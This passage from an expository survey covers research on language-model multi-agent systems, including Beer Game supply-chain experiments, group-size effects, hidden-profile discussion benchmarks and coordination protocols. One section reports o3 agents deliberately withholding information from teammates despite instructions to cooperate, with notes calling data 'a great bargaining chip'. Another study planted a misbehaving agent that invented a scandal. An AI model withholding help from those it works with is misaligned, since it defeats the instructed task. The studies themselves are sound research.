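If the probability is 20% at each contact, for example, the chance reaches 49% after three contacts. Baumann and Starnini put these chances into a standard theory of spreading on networks. The theory closely predicted how far posts would spread and how many agents had to share a post at the start for it to reach most of the network.

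Predictions based on the proportion alone were much worse. On networks where a few agents had very many contacts, their estimates of the final share of agents were off by 17 to 38 percentage points on average, depending on the post. For a post about gun rights on a sparse network, they missed a large outbreak.

The success of the full method is less surprising than it sounds, because the agents had no memory and saw only the post and two numbers, so the measurements described them completely. The study used one small model and one prompt, which told agents to maximise engagement, yet it still took about two million queries per post. Measuring agents with memories or different personas would take many more. These outbreaks are not strict information cascades, since the agents had no private evidence about a right answer.

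The researchers measured a response rule by observing the agent instead of asking it to describe itself. A company can do this with its own agents, but a wholesaler would need access to the same model and instructions to do it with a retailer's agent.

### Small groups and large ones

Group size can change the outcome even when every agent stays the same. *Group size effects and collective misalignment in LLM multi-agent systems* (Flint, Aiello and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment in which randomly paired agents each chose one of two words and scored points if their words matched. Each agent remembered its last five encounters. This is a coordination problem like the one with pallet sizes, so copying is sensible and neither word is correct. To simulate very large groups, the researchers recorded the model's probability of choosing each word for every possible memory and drew the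 agents' choices from those probabilities.

Researchers tested four models on 11 pairs of words. Groups sometimes strengthened a preference that single agents already had, and sometimes developed one when single agents had none. With GPT-4o and the pair "White" and "African", single agents were close to neutral, but larger groups settled on "African" more often.

| Agents in the group | Groups that settled on "African" |
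|---|---|
| 3 | 59.9% |
| 10 | 72.0% |
| 100 | 98.1% |
| 1,000 | 100% |

Groups could reverse the preferences of individual agents. Single Llama agents preferred "straight" to "gay", but groups of six or more tended to settle on "gay". The group size at which the outcome became certain ranged from two agents to about 10,000, depending on the model and the words. A test with a few agents may therefore not show how a thousand will behave.

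Large groups became predictable in the word game, while the song worlds, with 720 agents each, remained unpredictable, probably because the agents saw different information. In the word game, each agent meets one partner at a time and soon forgets old encounters, so in a large group early accidents average out and the model's built-in tendencies determine the result. In the song worlds, every agent sees a running total that includes the very first choices, so the effects of early luck can last no matter how many agents follow.

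## Language-model agents running a supply chain

In a supply chain, every order an agent places affects the stock it has to manage a few weeks later, whereas an agent that recommends a dull song suffers no consequences and the next agent makes a fresh choice. *When Supply Chains Become Autonomous*, by Long, Simchi-Levi and colleagues, tests whether language-model agents can cope with these delayed effects by having them play the Beer Game.

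Four agents running the same model managed the four stages. Each week, an agent's prompt listed its own stock and backlog, its last order and delivery, and the order it had just received, and the agent had to reply with a number. The researchers compared the agents with more than 100 Georgia Tech students who had played in teams. In follow-up tests, they ran a 25-week game 30 times with each of three models, using the classic jump in demand from 4 to 8 cases a week in week 5.

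| | Average cost | Standard deviation | As a share of the average | Worst result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 mini | $3,927 | $1,772 | 45% | $8,644 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | $4,026 | $2,103 | 52% | $8,912 |
| Qwen-3 4B | $1,585 | $406 | 26% | $2,847 |
| Six student teams | $6,239 | $5,598 | 90% | $14,755 |

(The researchers give the students' average as $6,739, but the six results they list average $6,239.)

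All three models spent less on average than the student teams, but two teams that spent heavily account for most of the students' average. The median student team spent $3,528, less than GPT-5 mini or Llama 4 spent in an average run. Only Qwen, the smallest of the three models, was clearly better than a typical team. On the other hand, the researchers left out a seventh student team that spent $79,879, far more than the agents spent in any of these runs.

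### What better models achieve without sharing

Older models did much worse. In a 20-week version of the game, GPT-4o mini spent $7,093 on average, more than twice as much as the students. Replacing it with GPT-5 mini cut costs by 70%, and replacing Llama 3.3 70B with Llama 4 Maverick cut costs by 82%. The agents received no extra information in either case.

Long and colleagues attribute the improvement to how the models decide. The newer models often set a target for their stock and ordered enough to reach it, while the older ones often gave no coherent reason for their orders. Much of the older models' loss therefore came from weak individual decisions rather than missing information. Stronger models have appeared since, so the loss due to poor decisions has probably shrunk further.

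### Inconsistency that grows up the chain

Even with the newer models, results varied widely between runs with identical customers, prompts and rules, a problem that doesn't show up in average costs. Across 30 runs with Qwen, the retailer's orders in the same week hardly differed, the wholesaler's differed more, and the distributor's and factory's differed most. At any one stage, the differences also tended to grow over the weeks.

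The law of total variance separates this inconsistency from ordinary reactions to demand. If *q* is an agent's order in a particular week and *D* is the whole sequence of customer purchases, then

variance of *q* = Var(E[*q* | *D*]) + E[Var(*q* | *D*)]

The first term, the demand part, measures how much the agent's average order changes when customers behave differently. The second, the decision part, measures how much its order varies between runs when customers behave in exactly the same way.

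A hypothetical wholesaler faces a quiet season or a busy one with equal probability. It orders 8 or 12 cases in quiet seasons and 14 or 26 in busy ones, depending only on how the model happens to respond. Its average order is 10 in quiet seasons and 20 in busy ones, so the demand part of the variance is 25. Its orders have a variance of 4 in quiet seasons and 36 in busy ones, so the decision part is the average of the two, 20, and the total variance is 45. Even if the wholesaler ordered the same average amount in both seasons, the decision part would remain.

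The decision bullwhip is the growth of this decision part from one stage to the next. To observe it directly, one experiment fixed customer demand at 4 cases every week, which made the demand part zero. Orders still varied between runs, modestly near the retailer and more at the upper stages and in later weeks.

A simple model shows why the variation grows. Suppose every agent sets its stock target at *θ* times its demand forecast, and the newest incoming order has weight *λ* in that forecast. Each week, an independent random error with variance *σ*² gets into the target. An error of one case affects two orders, because the agent orders a case too many and then a case too few when the target returns to normal. The retailer's orders therefore have a variance of 2*σ*². The wholesaler treats these errors as real demand and amplifies them. At stage *k*, counting from the retailer,

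decision variance ≥ 2*σ*² × (1 + Γ + Γ² + … + Γ^(*k*−1)), where Γ = 1 + 2*θλ* + 2*θ*²*λ*²/(2 − *λ*)

With *θ* = 3 and *λ* = 0.2, Γ is 2.6. The next table uses *σ*² = 1 and also shows what the same equations give when every stage forecasts from customer demand instead of incoming orders.

| Stage | Decision variance, forecasting from orders | Decision variance, forecasting from customer demand |
|---|---|---|
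| Retailer | 2 | 2 |
| Wholesaler | at least 7.2 | 4 |
| Distributor | at least 20.7 | 6 |
| Factory | at least 55.9 | 8 |

Sharing demand data targets the demand part. It tells an agent what end customers are buying, but it doesn't make the agent respond consistently to the same situation. In this model, it also keeps the upper stages from mistaking erratic orders from the stage below for changes in demand. But they still have to replace whatever they ship, so they pass those errors on and add their own.

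### More samples and more deliberation

A common way to make a language model more consistent is to ask it the same question many times and take the most frequent answer. Doing this for every order did not reduce the variation between runs, with either 10 samples or 100. Taking the median answer worked no better.

They conclude that the agents lack a stable ordering rule, and that asking repeatedly only reproduces the same faulty reasoning. This can't be the whole explanation, because the runs differed, and an agent that made the same mistake every time would produce equally bad runs. If a model is almost evenly split between ordering 8 cases and 16, even a vote of 100 samples can go either way. When such a vote goes differently in two runs early in the game, the next stage has different stock in each, and the runs diverge from there.

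Having several copies of a model discuss an order isn't a dependable remedy either. *EnterpriseBench* (Yang, Pan and colleagues, 2026) put a language model in charge of the retailer for 25 weeks, while fixed equations ran the other three stages. Among nine ways of organising the model's work, cooperative discussion between copies gave the lowest cost with DeepSeek-V3, about 19,400, and the highest with GPT-4.1, about 54,700. The copies all advised the same retailer, so this experiment doesn't test conversation between stages.

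### Which data help

Long and colleagues also added an orchestrator, a central program that had access to data from the whole chain and passed selected facts to the agents but made no decisions. When it reported what customers had bought in the current week, average costs fell for every model. The table gives results for the 20-week game, including those for a spending limit that needs no orchestrator.

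| | Nothing added | Current customer demand | Spending limit | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | $7,093 | $4,383 | $4,351 | – |
| GPT-5 mini | $2,142 | $1,765 | $1,608 | $1,596 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | $2,080 | $1,559 | $1,235 | $1,063 |
| Qwen | $728 | $678 | $708 | $652 |

(The researchers call the last model Qwen-3 4B in their discussion and Qwen2.5 3B in their detailed results.)

Demand data cut costs by 38% for GPT-4o mini, 25% for Llama 4, 18% for GPT-5 mini and 7% for Qwen. The smaller effects are uncertain. If each average comes from 30 runs that vary as much as those in the 25-week game, chance could easily produce Qwen's 7% difference, and perhaps even GPT-5 mini's 18%. GPT-5 mini also gained almost nothing from demand data once it had a spending limit.

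The orchestrator then sent five weeks of demand history with an analysis of how volatile demand had been. GPT-4o mini's costs fell to $2,171, 69% below the original figure. The stronger models did worse with this package than with the current week's demand alone. Long and colleagues think the extra material distracted them. The analysis may also have misled them, because demand in this game jumps once and then stays constant. For several weeks after the jump, a measure of volatility would make customers look unpredictable and a large safety stock look wise.

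According to the same article, information about stock levels and goods in the pipeline helped little and often made the bullwhip effect worse. The article gives no figures for this finding, so it is the hardest of the results to assess.

### When sharing stock levels did help

Jiang, Hong and colleagues (2026), in *Dynamics of Cognitive Heterogeneity*, found the opposite. They ran a 20-week Beer Game 32 times per set-up, with teams of four identical agents. In half of the set-ups, every agent could see the stock and backlog at all four stages. The researchers tested two ordinary models, DeepSeek-V3 and GPT-4.1, and two that reason at length, DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-5.

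| | Median order variance, stock hidden | Median order variance, stock shown | p-value | Total cost, stock hidden | Total cost, stock shown |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | 18.7 | 11.1 | under 0.001 | 751 | 585 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 12.3 | 9.5 | 0.042 | 487 | 407 |
| GPT-4.1 | 23.1 | 20.7 | 0.044 | 642 | 586 |
| GPT-5 | 13.9 | 11.9 | 0.018 | 567 | 412 |

Orders varied less and total costs fell in all four groups, by 9% to 27%. As in the human experiments, the p-values are probably too low, because the analysis seems to count all 128 agents in 32 games as separate observations. Samuel Kirshner's earlier replication with GPT-4, which Jiang and colleagues cite, found no significant effect (p = 0.573).

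Like the human players, the agents in every team gave too little weight to goods already on order, even when they could see the stock at every stage. Bullwhips also remained in the teams that shared information.

### Why the two studies disagree

The two experiments differ in several ways at once.

| | Long and colleagues | Jiang and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Models | GPT-4o mini, GPT-5 mini, Llama 4, Qwen | DeepSeek-V3 and R1, GPT-4.1, GPT-5 |
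| Customer demand | One lasting jump from 4 to 8 cases | Random, from 0 to 8 cases each week |
| Agent's goal | "Your total supply chain costs" | Its own costs |
| Main measure | Total cost | Order variance |

The results may disagree because the smaller models used by Long and colleagues handle long lists of figures badly. The choice of measure doesn't explain the disagreement, since sharing stock levels lowered both total cost and order variance in the experiment by Jiang and colleagues. A simple difference in ability doesn't explain it either, because the weaker models in that experiment also benefited.

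The instructions are a more likely cause. Jiang and colleagues intended the two conditions to differ only in what information the agents had. But they also told the agents that could see everyone's stock to use that information to make "globally optimal decisions", and told the others to decide solely on their own local state. Some of the improvement may therefore come from asking agents to consider the whole chain.

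Small changes in wording can greatly affect costs in this game. When Long and colleagues changed GPT-4o mini's goal from minimising total costs to minimising a weighted average of backlog and holding costs, its costs fell by 44%. They describe the effect on more capable models as negligible, but in the detailed results, costs rose from $2,142 to $2,620 for GPT-5 mini and from $728 to $1,236 for Qwen. Sharing demand data changed Qwen's costs far less.

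Differences in demand may also explain why stock data helped in one game and did harm in the other, though neither study tested this. When purchases vary randomly around a steady average, an agent that can see the other stages' stock will often find that they have plenty and that a large order from below is no cause for alarm. After a lasting jump in purchases, every stage runs short in turn, and an agent that sees its supplier running out may inflate its orders, as buyers do in shortage gaming.

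The results with demand data and with stock data don't conflict, because they concern different information. The evidence that current demand data helps is stronger than the evidence that stock data hurts, and no figures are available for the harm.

### One capable agent, or one open partnership

In most real supply chains, the agents will differ in ability and few firms will share their information with everyone. Jiang and colleagues tested the effect of differing ability by replacing one of four ordinary agents with a reasoning model. This helped moderately when the reasoning model was the retailer. But when it was the wholesaler, distributor or factory and information wasn't shared, it lowered its own costs while raising the whole chain's costs above those of four ordinary agents.

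The improved agent still neglected goods on order, so it wasn't making the best choices available to it. This makes it a less clear case of a locally sensible decision that harms the group. The paper suggests that stronger reasoning amplified the agent's reaction to distorted orders. This explanation fits the retailer's better result, since the retailer sees real demand, but the experiment doesn't isolate the cause. The harm disappeared when all the agents could see one another's stock.

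A separate experiment by the same group tested sharing between just two neighbouring stages (Jiang, Hong and colleagues, 2026, *LLM-based Agents in Supply Chain Games*). It compared no sharing and full sharing with three partnerships: retailer and wholesaler, wholesaler and distributor, and distributor and factory. The agents ran on DeepSeek-V3.1, Qwen 2.5 or Llama 3.1. Sharing significantly reduced order variance in every case, and the paper describes the benefits of partial sharing as comparable to those of full sharing.

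This would help firms, because two trading partners could start without waiting for the rest of the chain. But the paper, a short conference abstract, doesn't say how large the reductions were, so "comparable" ones could still differ considerably. It does show that DeepSeek's orders varied significantly less than Qwen's or Llama's under all five arrangements. When DeepSeek or Qwen agents replaced two agents in a Llama team whose members shared information, the team's order variance was similar to that of an all-Qwen team.

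### Limiting what an agent can spend

The spending limit in the earlier table is a guardrail, a rule outside the model that blocks certain actions. An agent that runs out of stock may overreact and order hundreds of cases, but the limit stops it from buying more than its remaining budget allows. This also protects the stages above, because the supplier receives a smaller surge in orders.

In the 20-week game, the limit reduced average costs by 41% for Llama 4, 39% for GPT-4o mini, 25% for GPT-5 mini and 3% for Qwen. The first three models gained at least as much from the limit as from demand data. Qwen benefited more in the 25-week game, where errors had longer to build up. Its average cost fell by 22%, its worst result improved by 45%, and the spread between runs fell from 26% of the average to 12%.

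The limit requires no communication during the game, but setting it required information about demand. In the 25-week test, the researchers set each agent's total budget at about 368 cases, twice the 184 that customers would buy over the whole game. A real wholesaler doesn't know next season's sales. If it guesses too low, its agent can't respond when demand really rises, and if it guesses too high, the limit will rarely have any effect.

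### Training one model for the whole chain

Reinforcement-learning post-training changes how the model decides instead of blocking its worst decisions. The model plays many simulated games, and training makes the decisions that led to low costs more likely. The training used group relative policy optimisation, which evaluates each decision by comparing several games from the same training step.

For example, suppose that in four games the wholesaler's costs from week 10 onwards are 60, 80, 100 and 160. The average is 100 and the standard deviation is about 37. The training algorithm scores each week-10 order by how many standard deviations its later costs fall below the average, which gives about +1.1, +0.5, 0 and −1.6. It then adjusts the model to make orders with positive scores more likely and those with negative scores less likely. The score counts costs to the end of the game because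 an excessive order raises costs only after the beer arrives.

The researchers trained a single model, shared by all four stages, on randomly generated demand. They then placed a separate copy at each stage, with access only to local information, and tested the copies on the usual jump in demand from 4 to 8 cases.

| Qwen-3 4B, 25 weeks | Average cost | Spread as a share of the average | Worst result |
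|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | $1,585 | 26% | $2,847 |
| After shared training | $952 | 13% | $1,353 |

Orders became nearly identical from run to run, and no agent at any stage ordered 100 cases or more in a week. Adding the spending limit improved results only slightly further. Much of the original inconsistency therefore came from the model's lack of skill at this task, and it could gain that skill without seeing more of the chain.

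The researchers also trained a separate model for each of the four stages on that stage's own costs, but orders remained erratic and the average cost was higher than with the untrained model.

They attribute the difference to coordinated feedback about the whole system. But in the most successful version of shared training, as in separate training, each decision's score depended only on the costs of the agent that made it. The clearest remaining difference is that the shared model learned from the experience of all four stages, while each separate model learned from a quarter of it. Shared training also means that every agent has partners that follow the same ordering rule. Human players became much steadier when the experimenters told everyone the best rule, and shared training may similarly settle how the agents will behave before the game begins.

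A firm can put a spending limit on its own agent without asking anyone. Shared training is practical for a company that owns the whole chain, but independent firms would have to agree to run the same model and to pool the cost records needed to train it.

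## What free conversation between agents fixes and what it does not

Independent firms may refuse to train a shared model, but their agents can still talk to each other. Although the Beer Game forbids this, in a real supply chain the wholesaler's agent could ask the retailer's agent why its order went up and learn about the festival. Ordinary conversation is the obvious remedy for missing evidence, and it is the baseline in the tests of the Ripple Effect Protocol.

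### Facts that nobody mentions

Psychologists use a problem called a hidden profile to study whether groups pool their evidence. The facts that everyone knows favour a wrong option, but the group can find the right one by combining the facts that only individual members know. *Systematic Failures in Collective Reasoning under Distributed Information in Multi-Agent LLMs* (Li, Naito and Shirado, 2026) introduces HiddenBench, a collection of 65 such problems for language-model agents.

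In one problem, four village leaders have to choose where to evacuate. All of them know that West City has well-stocked hotels beyond a bridge, that East Town offers shelter and volunteers beyond a tunnel, and that North Hill has only a school with little privacy. They also know that a mudslide has blocked the walking trails to North Hill, which leaves the driveway. Each leader has one further fact that the others lack:

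- The river is just below the bridge.
- A dam upstream will release water in a minute.
- The supply truck was heading for the tunnel.
- A massive fire has blocked the supply truck.

None of the four facts looks decisive on its own. A high river is an obstacle only if more water is coming, and a stranded truck is an obstacle only if it is in the tunnel. Together, the facts rule out the bridge and the tunnel, so the village should drive to North Hill.

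Li and colleagues gave three problems of this kind to groups of four people and to groups of four GPT-4.1 agents.

| Correct choices | Before discussion | After discussion | Given all the facts |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 13% | 39% | 60% |
| GPT-4.1 agents | 1% | 23% | 73% |

Discussion closed about half of the gap for people and less than a third of it for the agents. Across all 65 problems and 15 models, groups reached 30.1% accuracy after discussion, compared with 80.7% for a single agent that had every fact. The best groups, which ran on Gemini 2.5 Pro, reached 67%. Most of the problems were chosen because GPT-4.1 usually solved them with all the facts and rarely without them. Low scores before discussion are therefore expected, and the finding is the small improvement after it.

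The agents don't know that their facts differ. A leader who has read that the river is just below the bridge has no reason to think the others don't know this, or to ask what they have read. Private facts are also less likely to come up because only one leader can mention each of them. If each leader mentions any given fact they know with probability 0.3, a fact that all four know comes up 76% of the time and a private fact 30% of the time. All four private facts come up in fewer than 1% of discussions. The prompt made this worse by asking for messages of only one or two sentences.

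Once the agents agree early, they have no reason to keep looking. Li and colleagues report that weaker models settled on an option with remarks such as "I agree—let's choose East Town" before the agents had shared their private facts. More rounds didn't reliably help. GPT-4.1 groups were right 23% of the time after 15 rounds and 13% after 20, although with so few problems that drop could be chance. Telling the agents that their information differed raised accuracy to 37%, and telling them to share everything raised it to 47%.

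This failure differs from an information cascade. Cleo, the third shopkeeper, could see only her neighbours' choices, whereas the village leaders could send any evidence they liked but didn't realise it was worth sending.

### Getting the facts into the conversation

Li and colleagues tested whether the agents could have used the missing facts by putting everything each agent knew into its first message. On a sample of 18 problems, accuracy rose to 93% for GPT-4.1 and 98% for Gemini 2.5 Flash, so the agents could combine the evidence once they had it. Adding an agent that summarised the discussion after every round brought GPT-4.1 only to 24%, because the summaries could not include facts that no agent had mentioned.

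Full disclosure is impractical when agents hold long documents or trade secrets, so the researchers also tried a short protocol, without telling the agents that their facts differ. For two rounds, each agent shares one or two relevant facts and gives one reason why the leading option might be wrong. Each agent then summarises the strongest evidence and the remaining uncertainty, and votes.

| | Ordinary discussion, all 65 problems | Ordinary discussion, 18 problems | Short protocol, 18 problems |
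|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 34% | 4% | 80% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 55% | 17% | 73% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 39% | 4% | 74% |

(The 34% for GPT-4.1 is a weighted average of its results for groups of three and four.)

The jump from 4% to 80% probably overstates the benefit. All three models did far better in ordinary discussion on the full collection than on these 18 problems, which suggests that the sample was unusually hard or that the baseline discussions were less favourable. The protocol's scores for GPT-4.1 and Flash-Lite are still much higher than those models' ordinary discussion scores on the full collection.

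Asking for a reason against the leading option may account for part of the gain, but dissent for its own sake does not reliably improve accuracy. Instructing one of four agents to be adversarial raised accuracy on the three original problems from 23% to 49% for GPT-4.1 but lowered it from 89% to 31% for Gemini 2.5 Flash.

A moderator can also draw out facts during the conversation. *Consilience* (Babu, Kaur and colleagues, 2026) describes a system in which every agent reports, after each message, its estimate of how likely each option is. A controller then picks the next speaker and the kind of contribution to request, such as a new fact or a challenge to the leading option. Across 12 models, groups steered by simple fixed rules averaged 83% on HiddenBench. Groups that spoke in a fixed order averaged 26%, and agents that had all the facts but no discussion averaged about 70%. Accuracy fell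 most when the researchers removed the move that asks the agent who has spoken least for its facts.

The scores of the steered and unsteered groups are hard to compare directly. The steered groups' scores are all multiples of 1/45, so these groups apparently faced 45 of the problems while the others faced all 65. The method also tries out possible next moves before committing to one, which takes much more computation than generating the final transcript alone.

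Newer models may need less steering. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) reports a hidden-profile test in which groups of four agents chose between two options per problem. Groups running Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 chose correctly about 85% of the time. Groups running the other Anthropic models tested managed 17% to 36%, worse than chance, because the shared facts favoured the wrong option. A single agent with all the facts was nearly always right.

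### Agents that don't send what others ask for

Unlike the village leaders, who didn't know there was anything to ask about, a wholesaler knows that the retailer sees the sales figures and can ask for them. *More Capable, Less Cooperative?* (Yadav, Black and Sourbut, 2026) tested what agents do when they know exactly whom to ask and helping has no downside for them.

Ten agents running the same model held 100 pieces of information between them. Each agent always had two tasks, each needing four pieces. A public directory listed who held what. Sending a piece was free, the sender kept a copy, and every agent was instructed to cooperate and maximise the group's total revenue. The best policy is to ask the holders for whatever is missing, send whatever others request, and submit each task as soon as it is complete. Agents can request and receive pieces in one round and submit in the next, so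 ten agents with two tasks each can finish about 200 tasks in 20 rounds. A program that followed this policy finished 204.

Groups running OpenAI's o3 finished 34 tasks, or 17% of that optimum, while groups running the weaker o3-mini reached 50%. To find out why, the researchers automated one side of the exchange at a time. If a group still does badly when a program sends all the requests, its agents are probably failing to cooperate by not sending what others ask for. If a group still does badly when a program answers every request truthfully, its agents lack the competence to ask for the right pieces or submit finished tasks.

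| Share of optimum | Normal play | Requests automated | Replies automated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 79% | 99% | 89% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 65% | 91% | 80% |
| o3-mini | 50% | 17% | 92% |
| GPT-5 mini | 39% | 19% | 95% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 30% | 86% | 26% |
| o3 | 17% | 15% | 95% |

The o3 agents did nearly everything right except send information, while the Gemini 2.5 Flash agents sent it readily but were bad at asking and submitting.

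The result for o3-mini is harder to interpret. In normal play its agents truthfully answered 95% of requests, and the group did three times as well as it did with automated requests. Unwillingness to help can't easily explain this gap. The automated program requests every missing piece from every holder in every round, and some models may cope badly with so many messages.

The private notes that agents wrote before acting give further evidence that o3 withheld information deliberately. Explicit plans to withhold information or bargain with it appeared in 39% of o3's notes and in none of Gemini 2.5 Pro's or Claude Sonnet 4's. One note called a piece of information "a great bargaining chip", although all the agents had the same goal and lost nothing by sharing. Yadav and colleagues caution that such notes may rationalise a choice rather than cause it.

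A bonus of $1,000 for each piece of information sent, a tenth of what a task earned, raised o3's groups from 17% to about 49% of the optimum. Spelling out the best policy in the prompt raised them only to about 31%, but it raised GPT-5 mini's groups from 39% to 77%. The researchers conclude that ability doesn't predict cooperation, though eight models are too few to rule out a moderate link, and stronger models have appeared since. Still, the experiment removed every reason to withhold information, while real firms often have commercial reasons to do so.

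### When reading other agents' views makes a group worse

Even honest, relevant messages can do harm. In *POIROT* (2026), Dellibarda Varela, Sendra-Arranz and colleagues asked agents to work out which part of their own system had caused a failure. In the largest test, a simulated trading firm with twelve agents, the researchers made one agent misbehave, for example by inventing a corporate scandal. Each agent then voted privately on which of 15 components was at fault. A vote could name several components, and the one with the most support became the group's answer.

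The researchers varied what the agents had read before voting. For comparison, they gave the whole record to a single model outside the group.

| Correct answers, trading firm | DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | GPT-OSS 120B | GPT-OSS 20B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single outside model | 54% | 33% | 40% |
| Agents vote from the session log | 83% | 67% | 37% |
| After writing their own assessment | 85% | 83% | 67% |
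| After reading everyone's assessments | 36% | 34% | 54% |
| After also questioning one another | 67% | 48% | 50% |

Two of the models scored 49 percentage points lower after reading the other assessments. The drop came from a real but harmless oddity in a data feed, which contained financial results dated later than the simulated day. Many agents noticed it and mentioned the Fundamentals Analyst, the agent that used the feed. On their own, agents usually named the component whose problem seemed most serious, which was generally the true culprit. After reading that many others had flagged the analyst, they kept their own suspect and added the analyst to their vote.

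If eight of the twelve agents name the culprit and the other four name nobody, the culprit wins with eight votes. If all twelve then add the analyst, the analyst wins by twelve votes to eight, even though no agent has stopped naming the culprit. With GPT-OSS 120B, 82% of votes changed in this way, keeping the culprit and adding an innocent component.

Dellibarda Varela and colleagues describe this as an informational cascade that differs from the classic kind, in which agents drop their private signal. It is closer to herding on visible counts, as in the song experiment, because the summary that the agents read ended with a list of components that more than one agent had flagged. Removing that list, or asking each agent for a single root cause, might prevent much of the damage, but the researchers leave both ideas for later work.

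The harm occurred only in the trading firm. In a simulated rehabilitation clinic and a set of shorter cases, reading the assessments changed accuracy by about five points or less, in either direction. Those tests had no equivalent of the suspicious data feed. Unanimity still rose in all of them, so agreement among the agents became weaker evidence that they were right.

Agreement is also weaker evidence when agents share a source. In one experiment in *When Do Institutions Beat Intelligence?* (Han, 2026), several reports repeated the same misleading cue. Voting and debate among the agents preserved the error because each repetition looked like independent evidence. A small Llama model that accepted only reports it could match to an original record beat a much larger one without that check by 68 percentage points. Copies of one model may also make the same mistake without communicating. When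 30 agents in an Anthropic experiment started building a game at the same moment, 18 gave their branch of the code the same name.

### What reasons and confidence add to an answer

Research on debate between language models looks more closely at what agents should send. In these debates, several agents answer the same question, read one another's messages and answer again. In *Understanding Communication Failures in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026), an agent sees the others' answers, reasons and confidence scores from the previous round, then says whether it will keep or change its own answer.

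Reasons should be more useful than bare answers because an agent can check an argument and find the mistake in it. According to *Can LLM Agents Really Debate?* (2025), agents in a real debate should correct errors by exchanging reasoning, not just pool independent guesses. In practice the benefit is often small. Dellibarda Varela and colleagues cite earlier studies in which a single well-prompted agent matched the best discussion methods on most reasoning tasks, and debate didn't reliably beat combining agents' independent answers.

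*Debate Only When Necessary* (2025) reports a similar result for a small Llama model on StrategyQA, a set of yes-or-no questions that take several steps to answer. Agents that debated every question were right 70.74% of the time, the same as a single agent. They did better when they debated only if confidence in the first answer was low. In that setup, hiding the agents' confidence scores from one another lowered accuracy by 3.06 percentage points. This comparison does not measure how much the agents' reasons contributed.

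In principle, confidence scores can change which answer a group should choose. Suppose two agents answer "yes" with 60% confidence and a third answers "no" with 95% confidence. A majority vote gives "yes". But if both answers were equally likely at the start and the agents have independent evidence, the odds of "yes" are 1.5 × 1.5 ÷ 19, or about 0.12 to 1, so "no" has an 89% probability. If the third agent is overconfident, and is right only 55% of the time when it reports 95% confidence, "yes" has a 65% probability, so the majority's answer is more likely to be right.

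The scores therefore help only if agents are well calibrated, meaning that answers given with 95% confidence are right about 95% of the time. The agents receiving the scores also have to give them the right weight. *Enhancing Multi-Agent Debate System Performance via Confidence Expression* (2025) tries to achieve this by prompting debaters to pay special attention to the scores and examine low-confidence answers further. *Demystifying Multi-Agent Debate* (2026) warns that agents may ignore even calibrated scores or react to them badly, and uses reinforcement learning to train agents to state their own confidence and use other agents' scores.

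### Collecting messages and agreeing on actions

Somebody also has to combine what the agents send. Han tested this with a puzzle that had 12 possible answers and 16 clue cards, each of which ruled some answers out. Several workers copied their cards into a standard form. A program checked each copy against the original and put the valid copies into one table, which a final agent used to choose the answer.

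| Cards dealt | Decisive clues in the table | Final answer correct |
|---|---|---|
| 3 workers, 2 cards each | 36% | 26% |
| 3 workers, 4 cards each | 76% | 96% |
| 4 workers, 4 different cards each | 100% | 100% |

An 8-billion-parameter model with a table of this kind scored 58 percentage points higher than a 70-billion-parameter model that reasoned over the same cards without one. Han doesn't conclude from this that small models are better. The table adds nothing if a strong model can combine the clues by itself, and no model can use a clue it never receives.

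Searching software for security flaws suits this kind of sharing. Anthropic gave 45 agents a machine each, a shared forum and the same instruction to search 15 open-source projects. The agents reviewed one another's findings, and a separate arbiter decided which flaws were real and new. With Claude Mythos Preview, the group found 266 flaws using 27 million tokens, the small chunks of text that models process. Agents working separately on sections that the researchers had assigned found 21 using 6.5 million tokens.

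The raw totals exaggerate what coordination achieved. The coordinating agents used four times as many tokens and could search anywhere, and about half of their finds lay outside the core code that the separate agents had to search. Anthropic considers the two methods comparable in tokens used per flaw found in the core code. The methods had only 12 finds in common, so together they found more than either did alone. Mistakes also do less harm in this task, because an agent can check a reported flaw against the code instead of trusting whoever posted it, and an agent that misses a flaw doesn't spoil anyone else's work.

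Mistakes do more harm when agents change things that others depend on. *CoAct* describes a system in which agents search and calculate independently and post short findings to a shared memory. However, they must jointly choose any action that would alter a shared or outside system before one of them carries it out. For example, two agents helping a traveller could each look up flights independently, but would have to agree before either cancelled a booking. Across mathematics, web research, financial analysis and user assistance, the system outperformed a single agent, parallel agents that didn't communicate, and agents that talked without structure. It also used fewer tokens than free discussion. Adding more agents or using a stronger model didn't always improve the results.

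Joint choice addresses a problem that sharing evidence does not. For instance, the two delivery firms could agree on which road each will take before either sends out its vans.

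## Sharing how a decision would change: the Ripple Effect Protocol

The delivery firms can agree on which roads to take because each makes one simple choice a day. Firms in a supply chain make many decisions and rarely have time to negotiate each one. Under the Ripple Effect Protocol (REP), each agent still decides for itself but also tells its neighbours how its decision would change if conditions changed. Software running beside each agent condenses the neighbours' statements into a few values, which the agent uses in its next decision.

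The idea began with *Levels of Agentic Coordination*, in which Chopra (2025) imagined two million agents all trying to buy concert tickets the moment they go on sale. Chopra proposed that agents pick up early signs, through friends of friends, that other groups were moving from Friday's concert to Tuesday's. But if every agent received that hint, the crowd might move to Tuesday. In the October 2025 paper, Chopra and colleagues instead have agents exchange sensitivities, which describe how their decisions would change if conditions changed.

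Chopra and colleagues argue that conversation alone gives agents no rule for turning many messages into one result. For example, two agents may keep handing a task back and forth because each is waiting for the other to confirm. Voting and auctions have such rules, but the researchers consider them too rigid for agents whose preferences change and appear only in written reasoning.

### One round of the protocol

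The agents form a network in which each exchanges messages only with its neighbours. A wholesaler's neighbours are the retailer and the distributor. Each agent keeps its own coordination variables, such as a target stock level. A round then has up to four steps:

1. The agent receives its neighbours' decisions and sensitivities.
2. It makes its own decision, using its current coordination variables and its private constraints, and writes a sensitivity to go with it.
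3. The protocol combines the neighbours' sensitivities and updates the agent's coordination variables for the next round.
4. If the whole group has to settle on one proposal, the protocol takes the median of all the agents' variables.

(The paper's sample code updates the variables before the decision, so agents that run it react one round sooner.)

If *θ*ᵢ is a coordination variable of agent *i*, and *s*ⱼ is the sensitivity that its neighbour *j* sent in round *t*, the update is

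*θ*ᵢ(*t* + 1) = *θ*ᵢ(*t*) + Agg(*s*ⱼ(*t*) for every neighbour *j*)

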